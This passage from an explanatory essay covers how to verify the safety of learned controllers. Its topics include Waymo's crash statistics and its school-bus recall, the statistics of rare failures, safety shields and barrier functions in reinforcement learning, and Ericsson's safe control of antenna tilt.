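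Waymo ran a more demanding check before the launch. Its engineers reviewed 419 occasions on which a test driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have been in a collision started by someone else. Of these, 106 (25%) matched nothing on the list, and 46 of the 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in new ways. Kusano and colleagues conclude that the list already covered most of the conflicts that arose in road testing. But a quarter is a lot to miss for a list meant to be representative. The engineers added scenarios to fill the gaps, but that does not show how many more gaps a new batch of events would reveal.

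### Checking the simulator

All of these scores depend on how realistic the simulator is. Before each driverless launch, Waymo's staff re-create about 70 scenarios on a test track, using the same software and soft mannequins that the car can hit. Waymo requires at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track. In most runs, the simulated car must also be at least as far along as the real one at the same moment, so that the simulator does not overstate how well the car stops.

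The track check works only for pedestrians and cyclists, which the mannequins represent. In the San Francisco and Phoenix test, 52% of the scenarios involved another vehicle. Waymo also repeated the whole simulated test about ten times with the same software. The 95th-percentile change in a group's collision score was 1.5%, so chance differences between runs had little effect on the result.

Liu and colleagues checked their simulated traffic against Michigan's crash records. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records, and the mix of crash types was similar. This is good evidence that the simulated drivers crash about as often as real ones, but the comparison does not test how well the simulator reproduces the sensors of the car under test.

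### Situations nobody has thought of

Passing a scenario test shows how the car behaves only in situations that somebody thought of or a program generated. Developers can check for gaps by tracking how quickly new dangerous situations turn up. One of the criteria Favarò and colleagues describe includes the "rate of discovery" of new scenarios with a high potential for injury. If almost every dangerous event on the road resembles a scenario already in the test set, the set is probably missing few common ones.

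The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical tool, approximates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. If a fleet has recorded 1,000 dangerous events, and 40 kinds have occurred only once, the chance is about 4%. The estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, so a firm that moves into a new city or onto freeways has to start measuring again. It also depends on how finely engineers divide events into kinds. Favarò and colleagues publish no target for the discovery rate, so outsiders cannot tell how low Waymo requires it to be.

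A developer that discovers a dangerous situation may still be unable to fix it. In June 2026, Waymo recalled cars that could enter closed construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes at least eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, when Waymo updated the software. Three more cars entered closed lanes within days of the update. California banned Waymo from its freeways that month, and the company then suspended freeway driving nationwide, according to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Five months after the first recall, Waymo also recalled more than 4,400 cars for the same kind of failure.

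## Road miles and the statistics of rare failures

Public roads present situations that nobody put on a test list, so firms also count what goes wrong there. But serious failures are rare for both human drivers and software, so a short record without one proves very little.

### Three divided by p

Suppose a controller fails with probability p in each trial, where a trial might be a day of operation or a mile of driving. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs a run so long that a controller failing at rate p would survive it only 5% of the time:

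(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The top of the fraction is about −3, and for small p the bottom is very close to −p, so

n ≈ 3/p

The controller in the earlier earnings example had to fail on fewer than 0.32% of days to be worth installing. Showing that takes about 930 days without a failure, or two and a half years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7/p, or 1,475 days. Running 930 copies for one day gives the same number of trials but much weaker evidence, because the trials are no longer independent; if the day is dry, none of the copies will meet ice.

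In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. According to the summary in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show a lower rate with 95% confidence. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 mph. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

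A car that is only slightly safer than human drivers must be driven far more miles to show the difference. Chance alone moves a count of 100 deaths up or down by about 10, so a car that is 20% safer starts to be distinguishable from human drivers only after about 9 billion miles, the distance over which human drivers would cause about 100 deaths. Kalra and Paddock's own estimates run up to hundreds of billions of miles, and they concluded that test driving alone cannot supply the evidence before the cars go on sale.

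### Rates too low to test

Researchers on aircraft software had already met a harder version of this problem. The usual target for a catastrophic failure in an airliner is less than one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/p rule, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, or 34 years of running 10,000 copies of the system. Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written programs and letting them vote. The programs would almost never fail together if they failed independently. But joint failures are so rare that showing this independence would also take an impractical amount of testing.

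Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), looked at how much a clean record should reassure anyone. Take a tester who starts with no opinion about the failure rate λ, treating every value as equally plausible, and then sees t hours without a failure. The tester's probability density for λ is now t·e^(−λt), and the chance of another t hours without a failure is

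∫ t·e^(−λt) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1/2

Ten years without a failure therefore justify only even odds that the next ten will also be free of failures. Higher confidence has to come from other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system was designed.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's post to a mailing list for safety engineers, makes a similar point about cars. Developers always take precautions that give them some confidence in a car beforehand, so the realistic question is how much confidence the driving adds. The answer depends heavily on how confident they already were, and strong claims remain hard to prove.

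The road death rate is easier to test against than the aviation failure limit. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death every 3.7 million hours, roughly 270 times the aviation limit. A large robotaxi fleet can cover distances on this scale, but only if it is already carrying passengers.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo published the results in September. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from the percentages and differences it reported.

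| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

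Chance cannot explain differences this large. If the benchmark is right, even a count as low as three serious crashes is compatible only with a true reduction of between about 85% and 99%.

To build that benchmark, Waymo takes police-reported crashes and total mileage from state records for the areas where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It weights each part of a city by how much Waymo cars drive there, because dense districts have more crashes. The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, and the mileage total includes all of their miles, so in a comparison with a single fleet, dividing crashes by miles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

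Waymo raises the any-injury benchmark to account for crashes that people don't report to the police, using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't apply this correction to the serious-injury benchmark, so the 95% figure doesn't depend on it.

Differences in the benchmark also explain much of the difference between cities. Waymo's own rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles, while the human rate runs from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco but only 65% in Los Angeles. The reduction also varies by type of crash. In collisions between vehicles at intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes against a benchmark of 404. In front-to-rear collisions it had 88 against a benchmark of 169, and these make up nearly half of all its injury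 crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so in some of the 88 another driver may have hit the robotaxi from behind.

Waymo did the analysis itself, using methods that had passed peer review at the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), the latest of the peer-reviewed papers, covered 56.7 million miles and found no type of crash in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers. Outsiders can repeat the calculations for the newer data because Waymo must report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, and voluntarily publishes its mileage.

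Other kinds of data support the same conclusion. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, used insurance claims, which do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the study as finding that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars over 25.3 million miles. Compared with only the newest human-driven cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, so it needs no mileage data. If a technology prevents intersection crashes especially well, they should make up a smaller share of the remaining crashes, and the paper's results agree with Waymo's on this.

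The 82% figure comes from a comparison with the average driver, though, and as TechSpot points out, that average includes people who are distracted, tired or drunk. Waymo would also like to compare its record with that of sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. The figure therefore does not show how much safer a robotaxi is than a careful driver.

### What the record shows about deaths

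Waymo publishes no separate result for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant one. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. That mileage is just short of the 275 million miles that the 3/p rule requires if there are no deaths, and far short of the 435 million required if there is one.

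Any fatal crashes are among the three or so in the serious-injury category. Waymo's death rate is probably below the national average if none of these was fatal, and about average if all were. The comparison is rough because the national rate counts deaths on all roads, while Waymo counts crashes on city streets. Waymo also lists a case as "unknown" when it cannot get the police report in time.

Fewer serious injuries probably do mean fewer deaths, because speeding and drunk driving, which Waymo's software avoids, cause both. Waymo also cites its simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler. But a rare fault that kills people without first injuring many others would hardly show up in the injury figures.

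### A new driver with every release

These calculations treat Waymo's cars as a single, unchanging driver, but the company keeps changing the software. The release of August 20, 2025 reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and its replacement began to arrive on November 5. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put the fleet's mileage at about two million a week, so this release probably drove around 14 million miles as the main version. If it had no serious-injury crashes over that distance, the 3/p rule would put the upper limit at 0.21 per million miles, the same as the human benchmark. The upper limit for deaths would be about twenty times the national rate.

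Waymo replies that pooling is normal in vehicle safety research. Studies of automatic emergency braking, for example, often combine systems from several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for estimating what a technology has achieved so far. For a new release, Waymo relies on a review beforehand. *Safe to Deploy* says that safety-relevant updates go through the same analysis as the company's first driverless launch.

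Some evidence from the old release still applies after an update, because most of the system and its surroundings are unchanged. How much applies depends on how sure the engineers are that the update made nothing worse. Suppose they are 95% sure that the old release met its target and 90% sure that the new one is at least as good. If the two judgements are independent, they can be at least 85.5% sure that the new release meets the target before driving it (0.95 × 0.90). The 90% has to come from testing the new software and understanding the change, and more driving with the old version cannot raise it. Learned components make that judgement harder, because retraining can alter behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for the change.

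### The school buses

The August 2025 release made Waymo's cars worse at staying stopped for school buses. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo explained in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, that the software could now classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car could drive on while the stop arm was still out.

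Waymo dates the first known case to September 22, the same day that one of its cars in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it near students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after a media report of the Atlanta incident, and judged from the fleet's mileage that there had probably been others. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, after noticing that such events had become more frequent. Between November 5 and 17, the company fixed all affected cars with a software update, so none had to go to a workshop. It filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10.

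Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault, the last on November 14. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated November 20, the Austin school district listed 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five of them came after Waymo's November 5 assurance that updates were in place. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received the fix. But by mid-January the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

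The fault may also have begun before the August release. Education Week (2026) reported nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025 but did not give a date for each.

One of the later cases had a different immediate cause, a remote worker's mistake. On January 12, 2026, a car in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a worker in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. This preliminary account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, so the violation is not unique to robotaxis.

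A stopped school bus is easy to foresee, and any list of test scenarios should include one. People found it hard to foresee that predictions of other drivers that were meant to be better would lead the cars to treat a courtesy towards buses as a reason to pass them. Once the failure was known, its timing was very predictable. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon, which would have narrowed the operating domain to exclude most of the risk. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo declined to suspend service around schools and said its fixes were sufficient.

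NHTSA reopened that question in November 2026 with a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to review whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential and that Waymo reports no citations since March.

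Waymo reported no collisions from the August fault, so its crash rates do not measure how often its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. That failure should be counted per stopped bus encountered, not per mile. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. To show with 95% confidence that its cars illegally pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 consecutive encounters without a violation, all with the current software.

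## Shields and mathematical proof

Counting violations over 3,000 school buses is slow and has to start again with every release. For some rules, engineers can instead write the rule down, calculate in advance which actions could lead to a violation, and put a shield between the policy and the machine to block those actions. A shield makes a controller bounded without making it repeatable. Nobody needs to predict which permitted action the policy will choose, and the policy can change without weakening the guarantee.

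### Writing the rule and computing the safe states

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) sets out the method step by step. In one example, a learned controller opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank to save energy on heating. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

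The first step is to write these rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "if". G means "at every step from now on", and X means "at the next step". With one step per second, three of the tank's rules are:

G(level > 0)

G(level < 100)

G((closed and X open) → (XX open and XXX open))

The last line means that if the valve is closed now and open at the next step, it must also be open for the two steps after that. A run that breaks one of these rules does so at a specific step. The rule "the tank must eventually be full" is different, because an empty tank could still fill later.

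Next, engineers build a finite model of the environment, which needs only the facts that affect the rules. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow into the tank when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 flow out. The model leaves out how much energy the heater uses, which the policy has to learn by trial and error.

A computer then treats control as a game in which the environment may make any move the model allows, and the controller must follow the rules whatever the environment does. The states from which it can always do so form the safe set. The shield permits an action only if every outcome in the model stays inside that set. Opening the tank's valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which can add up to 6 litres, so the shield keeps a closed valve shut above 93 litres. At 95 litres the tank is still within its limit, but opening the valve could bring the total to 101.

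The calculation is easier to follow with fewer states. Suppose a delivery cart is rolling towards a flight of stairs. Each second, its controller chooses "faster" or "slower", which raises or lowers the speed by 1 m/s, up to a maximum of 3 m/s. The cart then travels at the new speed for a second. Once it stops, it stays stopped.

| Distance and speed | "Faster" leads to | "Slower" leads to |
|---|---|---|
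| 6 m at 2 m/s | 3 m at 3 m/s | 5 m at 1 m/s |
| 5 m at 1 m/s | 3 m at 2 m/s | stopped |
| 3 m at 2 m/s | a fall | 2 m at 1 m/s |
| 2 m at 1 m/s | a fall | stopped |
| 3 m at 3 m/s | a fall | 1 m at 2 m/s |
| 1 m at 2 m/s | a fall | a fall |

The computer starts with all the states in which the cart has not fallen, and repeatedly deletes any state from which no action leads to a remaining state. The first pass deletes the state 1 m at 2 m/s, where both actions end in a fall. The second deletes 3 m at 3 m/s, because the only action that avoided an immediate fall led to the state just deleted. The third pass deletes nothing, so the calculation ends.

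At 6 m and 2 m/s, the shield therefore blocks "faster". Once the cart sped up, nothing it did could prevent a fall within three seconds. It would still be 3 m from the stairs after one second, and if it then slowed down, it would be 1 m away after two seconds and fall in the third.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield enforces the rule as long as the environment behaves as the model allows, and that it never blocks more than it has to, given the model. Neither proof depends on how the policy works internally.

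### Before or after the policy chooses

The shield can come before the policy and give it a list of permitted actions, or come after it and replace unsafe choices with safe ones. The second arrangement works even with a policy already trained without a shield, but that policy may keep choosing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place permanently. In Alshiekh and colleagues' simulation of a car learning to drive around a block, the shielded car never hit a wall and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still hitting walls at the end of training.

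Brorholt and colleagues, who used the bouncing-ball problem as an example, also compared training with the shield in place to adding it only at deployment. They call these pre-shielding and post-shielding, though Alshiekh and colleagues use "post" in a slightly different sense. In one test, a simulated car had to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. The average penalty was 11,371 with the shield added at deployment and 6,912, or 39% lower, with the shield in place during training. Choosing the lowest-penalty safe replacement each time the late shield stepped in recovered only about 5%.

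A policy trained without a shield can come to depend on moves that the shield later blocks. Adding a shield to a finished controller will therefore probably reduce its performance, though retraining with the shield may recover much of the loss.

These shields also had a weaker guarantee than Alshiekh and colleagues'. A ball's height and speed vary continuously, so the computer has to divide them into cells, 3.6 million in the finest version. Rigorously calculating where the ball could go from each cell took 41 hours. Brorholt and colleagues instead simulated 16 starting points per cell, which took 19 minutes. With larger cells and only four points in each, the shield allowed an unsafe run. With the finest version, they found no unsafe runs in a million. By the 3/p rule, that puts the failure rate below about three in a million with 95% confidence, which is very good test evidence but not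 a proof.

### Barrier functions

For continuous systems, engineers can replace the list of safe states with a barrier function E, which assigns a number to every state s. It must be above zero in every unsafe state and at or below zero in every starting state, and no step from a state s to the next state s′ may increase it:

E(s′) − E(s) ≤ 0

If a function meets all three conditions, a system that starts where the function's value is at or below zero stays there and can never reach an unsafe state. The difficulty is finding such a function.

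Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, used barrier functions to shield neural networks. Existing tools could not verify the networks over unlimited time, so the team had a computer derive a much simpler program that roughly imitated each network. For a pendulum balanced upright, the program was the formula −12.05 times the angle minus 5.87 times the angular speed. A solver then found a barrier function for the program. While the system runs, the shield predicts the result of the network's next action. The network acts if the barrier function would stay at or below zero, and otherwise the simple program does, so the safety proof also applies to the shielded network.

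The team tested this on 15 simulated systems, with 1,000 runs each. Seven of the networks never failed. The other eight failed between 8 and 371 times without a shield and never with one. The shield increased running time by 2% to 10% on 14 systems and by 21% on the last, an oscillator. It overrode the oscillator's network 93,703 times, and about a quarter of those overrides were unnecessary. On a pendulum that had to stay within 30 degrees of upright, the shield prevented all 41 failures by overriding only 414 of five million decisions.

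The simple programs would have been safe on their own, but they were slower. A simulated self-driving car took 514 steps on average to settle into steady driving under the program, compared with 146 under the shielded network.

### Ericsson's antenna shield

Researchers at Ericsson, which makes mobile network equipment, applied temporal-logic shields to the control of antenna tilt. Tilting an antenna down strengthens the signal over a smaller area and reduces interference with neighbouring cells, but tilting it too far leaves some phones without coverage. In *Safe RAN control*, Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues (2021) simulated a city with seven base stations, 21 cells and 2,000 users. An RL policy tilted each antenna up or down or left it alone, and the shield blocked actions likely to break a rule that an engineer had picked from a list.

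*Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control* (Nikou, Orlić and colleagues, 2021), a short demonstration paper, reports that the shield reduced the number of unsafe states from 994 to 639, or by 36%, and that the total reward rose by 68%. These two results probably come from different runs. In the longer paper, the gain in reward came with a rule under which the share of safe states rose from 76% to 81.6%. In runs of equal length, that would have reduced 994 unsafe states to about 762, rather than 639.

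The gain in reward is also less impressive than it looks. A shield only removes options, so it cannot improve on the best possible unshielded policy. The unshielded policy used for comparison must have been well short of that. Nikou and colleagues suggest that the shield kept coverage and signal quality in a good range, and both count toward the reward.

Unsafe states remained partly because the shield blocked an action only if it had at least a 10% chance of leading to a violation. Smaller risks add up, so ten actions that each carry an independent 9% risk have a 61% chance overall of causing at least one violation. The team could have lowered the threshold, even to zero, but the policy would then have had less room to improve the network.

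The model was also approximate. The software built it from the policy's training data, sorted the measurements into a limited number of bins, and dropped any measurement that the rule did not mention. Nikou and colleagues left for future work the question of how much this reduced accuracy. Some of the 639 unsafe states may have followed actions whose risk the model underestimated.

### When the model is wrong

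The main objection to shields is that the proof applies only to the model, not to the world. Alshiekh and colleagues build this limit into the game by counting the controller as the winner if the environment does something the model does not allow. This is reasonable, because no controller can prepare for everything, but it means that the guarantee ends as soon as the model is wrong.

On a wet floor, "slower" might sometimes fail to slow the cart. The state 3 m at 2 m/s is in the safe set, but a single slip there takes the cart to 1 m at 2 m/s, and it falls. Engineers could add slipping to the model, but if the model lets the brakes fail at every step, no moving state is safe, and the shield would never let the cart start moving.

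A shield can instead limit the probability of failure. If the brakes slip 1% of the time, a cart that starts at 3 m moving at 2 m/s and keeps braking has about a 1% chance of falling, while one that starts at 5 m moving at 1 m/s has almost none. A shield with a risk limit of 0.1% would let the cart roll slowly at 5 m but not speed up there.

The engineers still have to estimate how often the brakes slip. If they have braked ten times without a slip, their best single estimate is zero, but a 95% confidence interval extends up to 31%. After 1,000 stops without a slip, the upper end falls to 0.4%. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build shields that keep the risk below the limit for every model whose probabilities lie within such intervals. The guarantee holds with a stated confidence, 95% in their experiments.

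In their simulations, shields based on single estimates often missed the required level of safety when data were scarce, while the new shields met it. However, the new shields were very cautious with little data, and in a slippery version of Pac-Man the smallest samples were not enough to build one. The method also assumes that the data come from the environment in which the system will run, so a thousand stops on a dry floor provide no evidence about stopping on a wet one.

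Shields can also adapt while the machine is running. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a train that must stop before a fixed point. At speed v, with brakes that slow it at a rate B, the train needs v²/(2B) metres to stop. If engineers know only that the brakes manage at least 0.5 m/s², the shield has to allow 400 metres for a train travelling at 20 m/s. If measurements during the journey show at least 0.8 m/s², 250 metres is enough. The proof requires that new information can only enlarge the safe set, so a better estimate never makes a safe position unsafe. The guarantee is statistical, and in this example it depends on assumptions about the measurement noise and how the train responds to commands.

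According to *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a shield may also block useful behaviour when the world no longer fits its assumptions. The paper proposes shields that revise their specification when this happens.

A shield that calculates risk over a limited number of steps can miss a danger further ahead. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn the probabilities during training and recompute the shield as the estimates improve. In one of their simulations, the policy chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one that carries a risk of an accident, then follows it for 100 steps. With a shield that looked 75 steps ahead, 40.1% of runs were unsafe, the same as with no shield. Looking 100 steps ahead made every run safe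 but reduced the average reward from 9.57 to 5.12. In another task, extending the look-ahead from 6 steps to 200 cut unsafe runs from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24. Safety required little sacrifice in Zhu and colleagues' tests, but in tasks like these, where the risky options bring the most reward, it can mean losing nearly all of that reward.

### Wrong rules and wrong inputs

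Even with a perfect model, a shield can enforce the wrong rule, because it follows the formula as written rather than what its author meant. Nikou and colleagues describe one of their rules in English as requiring that coverage, quality and signal strength relative to interference never all degrade together. Their formula is much stricter and requires all three to be good all the time.

A shield also needs correct information about the current state. A shield that detected a school bus's extended stop arm could have blocked the fault in Waymo's August 2025 release. But it would not have helped in Austin in January 2026 if it had relied on the remote worker's wrong answer. Laboratory tests can avoid this problem. When Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield on the video game *Seaquest*, the policy received only the screen image, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly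 from the game's internal state.

Alshiekh and colleagues accept that their method's main drawback is that it needs a model, but they argue that this is unavoidable. If an action is dangerous in some states and harmless in others, nobody can tell those states apart without some model of the environment. The model can also be far simpler than the world. A plumber could check the tank's flow limits in an afternoon, which nobody could do with a neural network. This is a good defence for tanks and trains, because engineers understand their physics well. It is weaker for city streets, where the model has to include everything that other drivers and pedestrians might do. If the model allows them every possible move, the car, like the cart on the wet floor, may never be able to set off.

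People can review a shield only if they can read it, but many shields are huge tables. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield with 232,216 entries, computed for a simulated three-lane motorway. The team summarised it in a decision tree with 57 nodes that shows how risky a situation is, and in smaller trees, averaging 45 nodes, that show which actions the shield allows in that situation. For instance, an operator who asks why a car may not keep its speed could learn that an obstacle is less than 5 metres away and only braking is safe. The team has not yet tested whether users understand these explanations.

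### Evidence from commercial products

All of these results come from simulations. The two industrial cases in Brorholt and colleagues' 2023 paper, a voltage converter and an oil pump, were computer models. Ericsson's shield had a screen for network engineers to choose rules and see blocked actions, but it was a demonstration, and Nikou and colleagues described a production version as still to come. None of these papers reports a shield running in a commercial product. This is only weak evidence that such products are rare, because firms seldom publish details of their control software.

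Firms do use simpler mechanisms that resemble shields, such as the hand-written rules that Shankar and colleagues' interviewees put on top of their models. Like shields, these rules block or replace a learned system's output, but the interviewees did not describe calculating the possible consequences of the outputs the rules allowed.

One likely reason firms would choose simple rules over proofs is the amount of calculation that proofs require. Halving the width of the cells quadruples their number for a ball with two variables, and multiplies it by 1,024 for a machine with ten. Barrier functions don't use cells, but they can be hard to find. For a line of eight simulated cars, with 16 variables, Zhu and colleagues' solver found a barrier function in nine minutes. When they allowed a more complex formula, which could have let the network act more freely, the solver found none within two hours.

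## Comparison with a trusted controller

A shield needs a written rule and a model of the environment. Engineers sometimes have neither, but they may have an older controller that has run for years at a standard everyone accepts. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues, 2020), by a team mostly from Ericsson, defines a learned controller as safe if it performs at least as well as such a baseline. Engineers then don't have to list every possible harm, because the operator has already accepted whatever harm the baseline does.

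### The antenna tilt problem

A mobile mast usually carries several antennas, each serving an area called a cell, and operators can change the downward tilt of each antenna remotely. Tilting an antenna down strengthens the signal nearby, reduces interference and lets its cell serve more phones, but too much tilt leaves gaps in coverage near the cell's edge. The best tilt for one antenna depends on the tilt of its neighbours and changes as people move.

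Many operators adjust antenna tilt with rules written by experts. A reinforcement learning (RL) policy could adapt to each cell, but its trial and error on a live network could cut off customers. *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2020) says this risk had kept RL tilt control out of real networks.

### Choosing between two proposals

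In Aumayr and colleagues' design, the RL policy and one or more baselines each propose an action for a cell: tilt up a step, tilt down a step, or do nothing. A selector then picks one proposal. The reward depends on three risk scores between 0 and 1, for poor coverage, poor capacity and poor quality (mainly interference with neighbouring cells):

r = −log(1 + coverage² + capacity² + quality²)

A cell with no risk earns 0, and the worst possible cell earns about −1.39.

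The team tried two selection rules. The first uses a neural network, trained on past data, to predict the three scores after each proposed action. The selector then carries out the action with the best predicted scores. Unlike Ericsson's logic-based shield, this method needs no written rule, but in an unfamiliar situation a wrong prediction could lead the selector to reject a sound proposal from the baseline.

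The second rule makes no predictions. The selector uses the baseline with probability k and the RL policy otherwise. At first k is close to 1. After every w episodes (an episode was 20 steps), the selector compares the average reward over the last w episodes, R_new, with the average over the w episodes before them, R_old:

k → max(0, k − d) if R_new ≥ R_old

k → k otherwise

Aumayr and colleagues settled on d = 0.1 and w = 2. Here is an invented run in which the baseline, working alone, earns −0.22 on average:

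| Episodes | Average reward | Change from previous pair | k afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | −0.22 | – | 1.0 |
| 3–4 | −0.21 | better | 0.9 |
| 5–6 | −0.35 | worse | 0.9 |
| 7–8 | −0.34 | better | 0.8 |
| 9–10 | −0.33 | better | 0.7 |

By the end, the RL policy makes 30% of the choices, although the results are much worse than the baseline's. This happens because the formula compares recent results with slightly older ones, not with the baseline, and k can never go back up. Chance can also give the RL policy more control. If rewards fluctuate a lot, about half of the comparisons will lower k even when the RL policy is somewhat worse than the baseline, and the policy will have full control after about 20 comparisons. So the second rule works if the RL policy really is improving, but it doesn't enforce the team's own definition of safety.

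The team simulated a city with 21 cells, the same size as in the tests of Ericsson's logic-based shield, and ran each experiment with 6 random seeds. The main baseline was a rule-based tilt algorithm already in use. Without a selector, the RL policy started out much worse than this baseline. With the predictor, it stayed close to the baseline from the start and soon did slightly better. With the falling k, it followed the baseline at first and overtook it later. A second RL algorithm showed the same pattern.

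These 2020 results cover only the early phase of learning, and Aumayr and colleagues did not count how often the combined controller performed worse than the baseline. Tilt had no effect on capacity in any of their experiments, so the simulation left out one side of the trade-off that makes tilt hard to set.

### Learning from the baseline's logs

Vannella and colleagues avoided trial and error on the network by training a policy only on logs of a baseline's actions and their outcomes. Such logs contain little data on actions the baseline rarely took, so an RL algorithm may greatly overestimate the value of a rare action because of one lucky result.

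Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping departs from the baseline only where data are plentiful. Suppose that in one situation the baseline tilts down 60% of the time, does nothing 38% of the time and tilts up 2% of the time. If the log has too few examples of tilting up, the method keeps that probability at 2% and gives the other 98% to whichever of the two common actions has the higher estimated value. Engineers set the threshold for "too few", and a very high threshold reproduces the baseline, while a threshold of zero gives ordinary RL with no protection.

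The team tested this in a similar simulated network with two baselines: a rule-based algorithm from a real network and an RL policy whose training they had stopped early.

| Policy | Average reward | Worst cell |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based baseline | −0.219 | −0.626 |
| Learned from its logs | −0.151 | −0.295 |
| Half-trained RL baseline | −0.327 | −0.527 |
| Learned from its logs | −0.278 | −0.486 |
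| Best policy found | −0.141 | −0.295 |

(Vannella and colleagues print the first −0.295 without its minus sign, almost certainly by mistake.)

With only 100 logged decisions, the policy trained on the rule-based logs closed 87% of the gap between its baseline and the best policy. However, its score in the worst cell varied erratically when the team changed the threshold. The team suggests this happened because the rule-based baseline nearly always does the same thing in a given situation, so its logs contain few alternatives. If so, a baseline's predictability makes its logs less useful for training, even though it also makes the baseline trustworthy.

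### Tilt control in commercial networks

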